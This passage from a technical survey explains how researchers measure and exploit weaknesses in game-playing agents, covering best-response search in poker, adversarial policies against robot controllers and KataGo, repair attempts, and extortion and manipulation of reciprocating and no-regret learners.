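The attacker that won 2,403 used *local best response*, which Lisý and Bowling introduced. It plays ordinary hands against the target and picks each move by looking one action ahead, rather than working out a whole policy in advance.

The attacker first works out how likely the target is to hold each possible hand. At the start, every hand that doesn't conflict with the attacker's own cards is equally likely. Whenever the target acts, the attacker multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the target would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. The tester has the target's policy, so the attacker doesn't have to guess these frequencies. If the target bets 80% of the time with one hand and 20% with another, a bet multiplies the odds of the first hand over the second by four.

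The attacker then considers each bet it could make. It adds up how often the target would fold in reply, and notes which hands the target would keep. To estimate what the rest of the hand is worth, it assumes that nobody will bet again, and works out its chance of winning once all the cards are out. With $P$ chips in the pot, $c$ chips needed to call and a raise of $a$, the estimated value is

$$U(a) = f P + (1-f)\,\bigl[\,w\,(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\,\bigr]$$

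where $f$ is the chance that the target folds and $w$ is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. Folding is worth 0.

Suppose the pot is 100, there is nothing to call, and the attacker has an even chance of winning. Checking is then worth 50. If a bet of 100 makes the target fold 60% of the time, and the attacker wins 30% of the time when the target calls, the bet is worth 60 + 0.4 × (60 − 70) = 56, so the attacker bets.

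Local best response takes little compute and needs no training, but it is greedy. Against a no-limit poker player that always calls, with 200 big blinds on each side, the best response waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to be ahead. This wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as the odds favour it, and wins 34 because later cards sometimes reverse the odds. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait through the first two of the four betting rounds, it won 49.

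The same restriction had a larger effect against Slumbot, one of the strongest programs of 2016. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, local best response won 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but it won 3,763 when it had to wait. With only pot-sized and all-in bets after the wait, it won 4,020. Removing options can't raise the most an attacker could win, so the gains came from preventing mistakes in a crude search. The search can also fail altogether, as it did when it was limited to the four actions that the 90-point program had planned for and lost to that program by 536.

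### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues designed *approximate best response* to search without relying on a rule of thumb about poker. It keeps the exact inference about hidden cards but replaces the one-action look-ahead with a deeper search. A neural network that learns to predict how well the attacker will do replaces the assumption of no further betting.

Before each move, the attacker runs many simulations. Each begins by drawing a hidden hand for the target, according to how likely each hand is given the target's actions so far. On its own simulated turns, the attacker favours moves that have done well so far or that the network rates highly, with some extra weight on moves it has rarely tried. On the target's turns, it draws a move from the target's own policy. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result. After the simulations, the attacker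 chooses its real move according to how often they chose each one. Completed games are used to train the network to predict both results and the moves the search chose most often, so later searches start from better predictions.

Because this search draws replies from the target's own policy, it keeps a trap that the target falls into, even if a good player would avoid it. An ordinary chess or Go search would discard that trap because it assumes that the opponent will reply well.

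The first version of the work, from 2020, included a test of the search against a badly trained policy in Leduc poker. The search found an exploitability of 4.46, summed over both seats, which is 93% of the true value of 4.78. Head-to-head play had understated the same weakness. The near-equilibrium policy mentioned earlier won only 0.72 a hand against the badly trained policy, while a best response would average 2.39, half of 4.78.

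In limit hold'em, the 2020 search found only 69% of what a best response would win from a player who always calls, which is about the simplest target imaginable. The version that Timbers and colleagues published in 2022 found 97% against the same target. Local best response found 99%, since its assumption that nobody will bet again suits an opponent who never bets. Against a player who acts at random, local best response found only 65%, while the learned search found 90%.

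Slumbot was harder to exploit. Against a close reproduction of the 2016 program, the learned search won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This was more than local best response won without the waiting rule, but less than a third of the 4,020 that local best response won with it. The learned search could also have waited through the first two rounds, but it evidently never learned how much it could gain by doing so. Each learned attacker used about 130 of Google's specialised AI chips.

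For Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two programs that differed in how they had learned to judge positions. One program won about 77% of the games between them, yet the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against this stronger program and only 20% against the weaker one. The researchers then trained the attacker in stages, starting against a target that ran one simulation per move and moving up through 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 to the full 800. The attacker kept what it had learned at each stage, and its win rate rose to around 90%. The original 20% and 40% therefore depended more on how the attacker was trained than on the programs, and they are weak evidence for which program is more exploitable.

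In chess, the 2020 search beat an early version of its target but failed against later ones. It never won a game against them, so it had no success to learn from. The later versions may have had no weaknesses to exploit, or an attacker starting from scratch may have been unable to find them. The staged training in Go suggests that the second explanation is plausible.

### Why every such figure is a lower bound

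A best response earns at least as much as any other attacker. If a search produces an attacker $a$ against a target with policy $\pi$, then

$$u_A(\pi, a) \;\le\; \max_{a'} u_A(\pi, a') = u_A(\pi, b(\pi)).$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the target really can suffer any loss beyond the game's value that the search finds, and its worst possible loss may be much larger. A heavy win by even a crude attacker therefore proves that the target has a serious weakness, but an attacker that wins nothing may have met a sound target or searched badly.

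The bound holds only if the attacker cannot see the target's cards, though it may know the target's policy. The attacker's winnings are averaged over a limited number of games, so the bound has a margin of error. A tester who trains several attackers and reports the best should score it again on fresh games, because its top score was probably partly luck. In general-sum games, the inequality limits only the attacker's profit, so a better search may find a more profitable attacker who does the target less harm, as the seller with fast delivery did.

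Testers can check a search on targets whose best response they already know. Timbers and colleagues did this with random players and rough approximations of equilibrium in small games, and their search usually achieved at least 95% of what the best response would win. *AlphaExploitem* similarly divides its poker agent's winnings by the most that a fully informed opponent could win, to make results against very different opponents comparable. Passing such a check is only weak evidence that a search will work on harder targets. The search that missed most of Slumbot's weakness had achieved 99% of the estimated maximum against a player that always calls in the same game.

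Another precaution is to search in several ways. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with systems of up to thousands of agents, builds three attackers. Two learn by different reinforcement learning methods, and the third looks a single step ahead. The paper reports the best result as a lower bound. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) covers games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as an amount of money. One of its methods trains several attackers alongside the target. All of them learn, with more weight on the better ones, because when only the best attacker learned, the others sometimes never improved enough to be useful. Another method trains a network that takes in the target's policy and produces an attack on it. When the target changes, the network can adjust immediately, whereas a single attacker would have to relearn.

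Most recent work on large games trains a new attacker against each version of the target. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exploitability exactly in two small poker games. In larger games, it trains a new attacker for 10,000 updates against each saved version of the target. Even though every attacker gets the same number of updates, exploitability could seem to fall when it hasn't, because training may make a weakness in the target harder to find without removing it.

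The same doubt applies to a result from Liar's Poker, a game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play small versions of the game. They froze Solly at different stages of training and set new attackers against each stage, with a separate attacker for each seat. In the three-player game, attackers won about 1.0 unit a round from a version of Solly with 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 from well-trained versions. For comparison, winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round.

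Dewey and colleagues also tried an attacker with hidden layers four times as large. It did no better, so they conclude that network size wasn't limiting the attackers. That seems right, but the larger attacker used the same learning method, and a different kind of search might find a more damaging one. The remaining 0.25 is still solid evidence. In the two-player game, Solly won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players, which is consistent with equal skill. Against its trained attacker, it won 44% of 1,000 hands and lost money by a margin well outside the statistical error. This shows that a small network that had practised on Solly could beat it reliably. The human match was too short to show whether people could.

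### How hard a weakness is to find

Timbers and colleagues suggest also recording how much training an attacker needs, and they illustrate this with two Leduc poker policies. One always folds, so it is easy to see how to beat it, and it has an exploitability of 1. The other comes from seven rounds of a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm and has an exploitability of 1.01. The scores are almost the same, but the attacker needed more training to exploit the second policy.

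A simple way to measure this is to choose a level of damage that would matter and record how much practice an attacker needs to cause it. For the buying agent, the damage might be an overpayment of 5, with practice measured in trial purchases. An owner could then compare that count with the number of purchases one seller is likely to see.

The measured difficulty of exploiting an agent depends on the attacker as well as the target. The Go programs looked fairly hard to exploit when the attacker started from scratch, and much easier after it had practised on weakened versions of them. A better search might find the same weakness with less effort, so measured difficulty is only an upper bound on the effort needed. Measured damage is likewise only a lower bound on the possible loss, so both measurements can make the target look safer than it is.

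Finding the most damaging opponent is also harder with less access to the target. The learned search needs the target's probabilities at each decision, which a real opponent usually can't get. Timbers and colleagues suggest that an attacker who sees only the target's moves could query it repeatedly or train an imitation of it. Errors in the imitation would weaken the attack, but anything it won from the real target would still count as exploitation. Johanson and colleagues' least exploitable program could lose up to 135 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but they doubted that anyone without its complete policy could win that much. Keeping a policy secret may therefore protect an agent. The protection is weaker if thousands of firms use the same agent, because only one attacker has to do the searching. Once somebody has worked out that six refusals get the best price, every other seller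 can do the same without practice.

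## Can an agent that beats every ordinary opponent still be exploitable?

Many of the strongest game-playing agents learn by *self-play*, playing a very large number of games against copies of themselves. If one copy finds a way to beat the other, further training should teach the other to defend against it. In idealised versions of this process, play converges to an equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. An agent strong enough to beat everyone it normally meets might therefore have few weaknesses left. Researchers have tested this by training *adversarial policies*, attackers that learn to beat one particular target rather than to play well in general.

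### Opponents that barely fight

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that control simulated robots in two-player contests, including penalty kicks and sumo wrestling. In another contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The targets had practised for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues then stopped each target from learning further and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. This attacker could observe how the target acted but had no access to its internal workings.

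The attacker playing the blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. The attacker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

The attacker must have found something more specific than unusual behavior, because a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. Gleave and colleagues then hid the attacker from the runner by replacing the attacker's real position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner now won 99% of its games against the attacker, but the same change raised its losses against the ordinary blocker from 47% to 78%. The attacker was therefore winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. An ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by having more information, but the runner did worse when it could see the attacker.

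The attack was less successful in sumo, where a player who falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attacker did much worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker needs many joints to control, because each one gives it another way to influence what the target sees. That is plausible, but four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

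Training the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained against the attacker alone lost its ability to handle an ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both opponents kept more of that ability, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the original had, now by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. This suggests that retraining stopped the original attacker from confusing the runner but left the runner open to a different tactic.

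These robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might just have been due to a lack of skill. To find out, researchers needed a target that was better than any human.

### Beating KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and KataGo then searches ahead from the current position. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Even without search, it plays about as well as a top European player.

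Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an attacker against it, starting from a random network. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies, much as Timbers and colleagues' attacker did with its targets. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then the strongest with increasing amounts of search. The first attacker relied on an end-of-game scoring weakness like the one Timbers and colleagues had found. The researchers blocked this by stopping KataGo from passing too early, then trained another attacker. Training the second attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

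The second attacker also beat KataGo with the passing rule switched off:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker's win rate at 10 million visits has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points because it rests on only 50 games, but the attacker clearly still won more often than it lost.

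These results give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the value of Go is 0 for a player who takes each colour equally often. A target that loses 97.3% of such games averages 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946, so its exploitability is at least 0.946, where 1 means losing every game.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but does not take them. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website on these attacks, notes that KataGo can remain confident many moves after its position has become hopeless. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move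 before losing the ring.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, which helps to show that it beats KataGo by exploiting a weakness. A program that beat KataGo by being better at Go would beat amateurs too. Giving the attacker more than 600 visits a move didn't help it, which suggests that its success doesn't depend on looking far ahead.

### Did the attacker have unrealistic access?

Wang and colleagues let their attacker query KataGo's network on any position, as often as it liked, while KataGo stayed fixed. A tournament opponent doesn't have this advantage. One could reasonably object that any fixed program might lose to someone who can practise on a copy for long enough, and that such a loss is weak evidence about ordinary use.

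Anyone can download KataGo, so for this program the access was realistic. Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker without such access by playing it, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, even though its search was still predicting KataGo's replies. These rates are far below the 97% it achieved against KataGo, so access to the particular target made a big difference to the automated attacker. They are still remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, since even the best humans almost never beat these programs.

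Human use of the attack is stronger evidence. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to carry out the strategy without a computer's help. The researcher then won 14 of 15 games on a public Go server against a KataGo-based program unconnected to the research team. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people later used the strategy against several more top programs.

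Access to the network therefore mattered much more for finding the weakness than for using it. Go enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Once the automated search had found one, people could learn to exploit it from a few game records and use it against programs whose networks they had never queried, so a program with a secret network was still at risk if it shared the weakness with a public one.

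### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days. Still using a ring, but in a slightly different way, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

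Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They wanted a program that avoids game-losing blunders a human would not make, takes a lot of compute to train an attacker against, and can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer.

Their second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training, and the rest was self-play to preserve its general skill.

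The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a type that combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

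All three defences worked well against the original attacker. It never beat KataGo after training on cyclic positions, and it won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After nine rounds of the arms race, KataGo also beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. Newly trained attackers did much better:

| Defended program | New attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
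|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

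The non-cyclic attacker leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, and the attacker revives a group that had seemed dead. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, so the mistake does not come from missing information.

These attackers used much less compute than the programs they beat. The non-cyclic attacker used 6% as much as its target, the separately trained one less than 5%, and the final attacker in the arms race 26%. But the arms race did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched more. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% as KataGo went from 512 visits to 4,096, whereas the original attacker had still beaten the original KataGo 97% of the time at 4,096 visits. The final-round attacker shows that this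 improvement was incomplete.

Most of the compute in the arms race went into finding attacks, which took 18 times as much as teaching KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, and for training methods that let an agent learn more from each one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes one possible faster method, MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for situations where a policy fails. It is not yet known whether such a search would find anything as damaging as the cyclic attack in Go.

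### Stronger programs since 2024

KataGo has kept improving, and its training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026. Their ratings come only from games against other KataGo networks, so the ratings are a poor guide to how these networks would do against an attacker trained to beat them.

KataGo's developers have also worked on blind spots more generally. The release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental feature from October 2025 that stores good moves KataGo at first overlooked. If someone analysing a game steps forward until KataGo finds such a move, then steps back, KataGo is more likely to take it into account. This helps with reviewing games but not with live matches, where nobody can step forward and back.

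By August 2026, KataGo had also released a transformer network. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to a cyclic attacker, so the new design alone doesn't show that the weakness is gone. A network that combines convolutional and transformer parts may do somewhat better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested one on ring positions and against the cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust than a similar convolutional one, but still vulnerable.

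Two results in Go illustrate how exploitable a strong agent can be. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage and had five hours to think in the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He avoided fights and held on to territory, but his win still surprised people who had expected KataGo to win. The researcher who used the cyclic attack, by contrast, had given a KataGo-based program a nine-stone advantage and won. The programs and conditions differed, so the eleven-stone gap between these handicaps doesn't measure the size of the weakness. But no plausible difference in Go skill between the two humans could explain the gap.

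### Why strength did not bring robustness

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause of the cyclic weakness, because programs with different networks share it. When KataGo plays itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way. The side that could capture a ring misses the chance, so the other side rarely loses anything by leaving it open, and training does little to correct the mistake.

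This explains how the weakness could arise better than it explains why it survived the repairs. By then, KataGo had practised on many cyclic positions, but it still lost when an attacker changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular examples but not the general principle that a ring can be captured, an idea beginners pick up quickly.

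Training also rewards average results, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose a program misjudges a type of position that arises in one self-play game in 100,000, and loses whenever it does. Fixing the mistake would raise its win rate by only a thousandth of a percentage point, so training barely rewards the fix. But an attacker who can bring about that position in 97% of games will win at least that often.

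Strength at Go isn't fully *transitive*, because it can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The cyclic attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier argument that such cycles should become rarer in real games as players get better. That may hold for players who are trying to play well, but it doesn't protect against an attacker that has learned only to beat a single opponent.

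It is less clear whether KataGo has a few stubborn flaws or an almost endless supply. A reader who commented on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attacks, raised both possibilities and considered the second much more worrying. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were cyclic, which suggests one flaw that is hard to remove. But the same search method also found two separate problems, the scoring weakness and the two-stone gift.

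Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to achieve robustness, because the programs far surpass humans, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and training already pits the program against an opponent. Results from other games are mixed. Top-rated Pokémon agents also lost to trained attackers, while the limit poker program Cepheus is almost unexploitable. Its makers aimed directly at an equilibrium, and the game was small enough for them to check how close they had come.

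## Can an opponent exploit the way an agent learns or reciprocates?

Many agents change their behavior based on past interactions, so a counterparty can give up some profit now to influence what the agent does later. For example, a buying agent may cooperate with sellers who cooperated before, or its owner may retrain it every month on its own past deals. The attackers in the Go experiments had no such influence because they trained against a frozen program, and nothing they did could change how KataGo would play in the next game.

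Researchers usually study this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. After every round, each player sees what the other did and chooses again.

### Reciprocity

*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. An opponent can earn 5 by defecting against it, but must accept 0 in a later round to get it to cooperate again. No opponent can therefore get far ahead of tit-for-tat, and over a long game the two players' average payoffs come out equal. Both averages may still be low. If the opponent always defects, each player averages about 1.

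A more forgiving agent is easier to exploit. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat but overlooks half of all defections. An attacker who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 each time it defects, because it cooperated in the round before and the agent copies that move. It earns an average of 1.5 when it cooperates, because the agent retaliates for the previous defection half the time. The attacker averages 3.25 overall, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating, and the agent averages 2.

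The forgiving agent's policy is fixed, so an attacker can search for a best response to it in the usual way. The attacker can also fix its own policy so that the target's best response is to give in.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. They call the policies that do this *zero-determinant strategies*, because their proof works by making a determinant equal zero. In one of their examples, the extorter takes three times as much as the target of everything above the 1 point that both would get by defecting:

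$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1)$$

where $s_X$ is the extorter's average score and $s_Y$ the target's. The extorter needs to remember only the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Extorter's chance of cooperating | Extorter's points above 1 | Target's points above 1 | Extorter's minus three times target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
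| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only the target cooperated | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows why the relation holds. After a round in which both cooperated, the extorter's chance of cooperating drops from 1 (it has just cooperated) to 11/13, a change of −4/26. The other rows' changes are −13/26, 7/26 and 0, so each change is the last column's number divided by 26. Over a long game, these changes must average out to zero, because the extorter cooperates about as often in rounds 2 to 1,001 as in rounds 1 to 1,000. The last column must therefore average zero too, so the extorter's surplus is three times the target's.

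If the target always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The extorter averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 ≈ 3.73 and the target averages 21/11 ≈ 1.91. If the target always defects, the extorter soon stops cooperating for good, and both get 1. Full cooperation by the target maximizes both players' payoffs.

Whether a target that scores 1.91 has been exploited depends on the baseline. It gets 0.91 more than it could guarantee itself by defecting, but 1.09 less than it would get if its partner cooperated in return. The extorter can't take everything, because the target needs some reason to cooperate. At a factor of 5, the extorter's best score is 3.94 and the target's is 1.59. As the factor grows, the extorter's best score approaches 4.33 and the target's approaches 1, where cooperating would gain the target nothing.

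More memory doesn't help the target. Press and Dyson prove that, against a player who remembers only one round, any policy with a longer memory gives the same scores as some policy with a one-round memory. They also simulated a target that repeatedly adjusted its policy in small steps to raise its own score. In every run, it ended up cooperating fully with the extorter, though they didn't prove this must happen.

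### Refusing to yield

Extorters do badly against each other. If both players enforce a factor of 3, each one's surplus must be three times the other's, which is only possible if both surpluses are zero, so each player gets 1 point a round. *The Art of War*, a study of strategies in evolving populations, cites a result by Adami and Hintze that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable under evolution. It adds that these strategies can be effective if players can recognise one another and treat their own kind differently. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that does well across diverse settings.

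A target can also refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusal reduces the target's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extorter's by 2.73, so an extorter who notices may lower the extortion factor. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to the target, refusal only hurts both sides.

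The outcome therefore depends on which player commits to a strategy first. An attacker that optimises against a known tit-for-tat player will cooperate, because nothing else earns more. A target that optimises against a known extorter will also cooperate, which gives the extorter the larger payoff. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that fit this pattern. When the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and more than half of the extorting programs ended with a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may have given in because they saw little point in resisting a program, but the experiments don't establish this.

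### Regret and swap regret

The extorter relies on a target that will find its own best response. Many learning programs come with a mathematical guarantee about how well they do this, usually a limit on their *regret*. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by using the best single option in every round, with the counterparty's moves unchanged. *Swap regret* is how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing each option it used with a better one.

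Suppose a buying agent chooses among three suppliers each week. It uses supplier A for five weeks and then C for five weeks, with these savings on offer:

| Supplier | Saving per week, weeks 1–5 | Saving per week, weeks 6–10 | Total if used throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The agent saves 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15. No single supplier would have saved it more, so its regret is zero. But in the five weeks when it used C, it saved 1 a week and could have saved 3 a week with B. Its swap regret is therefore 10, or an average of 1 a week over the ten weeks.

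In symbols, if the learner chose option $b_t$ in round $t$ and the counterparty did $a_t$,

$$\text{Regret} = \max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(b,a_t)-u(b_t,a_t)\bigr], \qquad \text{Swap regret} = \max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(\phi(b_t),a_t)-u(b_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each option. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the counterparty does. A *no-swap-regret* learner has the same guarantee for swap regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes no regret as a sort of lower bound on rationality that simple algorithms can meet.

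### Milking a learner

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that a seller can take nearly all the value that some no-regret learners would get from an item. In the paper's setting, the buyer's value for the item changes at random each round. Suppose it is equally likely to be 60 or 100. A seller limited to one price does best with 60, which always sells, while a price of 100 sells only half the time and brings in an average of 50 a round. The buyer's value averages 80, so at a price of 60 the buyer keeps an average of 20 a round.

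Now suppose the buyer is *mean-based*, meaning it almost always picks the bid with the best record so far. Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights and EXP3. The seller gives the item away to high bidders in the early rounds, so high bids build up a good record. The seller then charges high prices, and the buyer keeps bidding high until its losses cancel its early gains. By timing the change differently for different bids, the seller can bring its average revenue as close as it likes to 80, leaving the buyer with almost nothing. The buyer still has no regret in the technical sense, because no single way of bidding would have done noticeably better over the whole period.

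Braverman and colleagues point to earlier evidence that most bidders for advertisements on the search engine Bing behave much like no-regret learners. But their full-extraction auction is unnatural, because a buyer sometimes has to bid more than the item is worth. If the seller can only use auctions in which overbidding never benefits the buyer, and the buyer never overbids, the seller can't always take the full value. The seller can still earn more than the best fixed price would bring by starting with a high minimum price and lowering it over time. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the full-extraction result to auctions with several mean-based buyers. The seller needs to know only that the buyers are mean-based, not which algorithm each one runs.

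Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, gave a simple game in which the same thing happens. A planner chooses Top or Bottom, and a learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Here is a version with convenient numbers, listing the planner's payoff first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants to play Bottom while the learner chooses Right, but a learner that expects Bottom prefers Mid. The planner's *commitment value*, or Stackelberg value, is the most it can earn by announcing a policy, which may be random, and letting the learner choose its best response. In this game it is 0. If the planner announces Bottom more than half the time, the learner picks Mid and the planner gets −2. If it announces Top at least half the time, neither of the learner's other options gives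 the planner more than 0.

Against a learner that always picks the option with the highest total so far, the planner can play Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for 100. During the first 100, the learner settles on Left, whose total rises to 10. After the switch, the learner stays with Left for another 10 rounds, until its total is back to 0, and then moves to Right. Mid now gains a point every round, but it lost 100 in the first half and doesn't catch up until the end, so the learner plays Right for the last 90 rounds. The planner earns 2 in each of them, an average of 0.9 over the whole game. Real mean-based learners shift more gradually, but Deng and colleagues prove that the planner can earn close to 1 a round against any of them in a long enough game of this type.

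This literature calls a learner *manipulable* if a planner can earn more than its commitment value, so the term describes the planner's profit, not the learner's loss. The learner in the example ends with a total of 0, which it could have guaranteed by always choosing Right. It missed 90 points by not playing Mid in the last 90 rounds, but it lost little compared with what it would have earned against a planner who had committed. The buyer in the auction, by contrast, is much worse off than under a fixed price.

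### What no-swap-regret learning prevents

A no-swap-regret learner would have escaped this trap. As Hartline explains, it keeps a separate record for each option it uses. When it moves to Right, it starts recording how the alternatives would have done in the rounds when it plays Right. Mid is ahead by a point a round from the start, so the learner soon switches to Mid.

Deng and colleagues prove that no planner can average more than its commitment value against such a learner in the long run. They sort the rounds by what the learner chose. In the rounds when it chose Right, the planner played some mix of Top and Bottom. If Right was a poor response to that mix, the learner has swap regret, so this can't happen often. If Right was a best response, the planner earned no more in those rounds than it could have by announcing that mix. The same reasoning applies to each of the learner's options,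 so the limit also holds for the planner's average over all rounds.

The no-swap-regret guarantee is also necessary to protect a learner in all games. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to turn any situation in which a learner has high swap regret into a game where a planner earns more than the planner's commitment value. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) points out that a planner facing a no-swap-regret learner does best in the long run by playing its commitment policy in every round. Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection in zero-sum games and in games where the learner has only two options.

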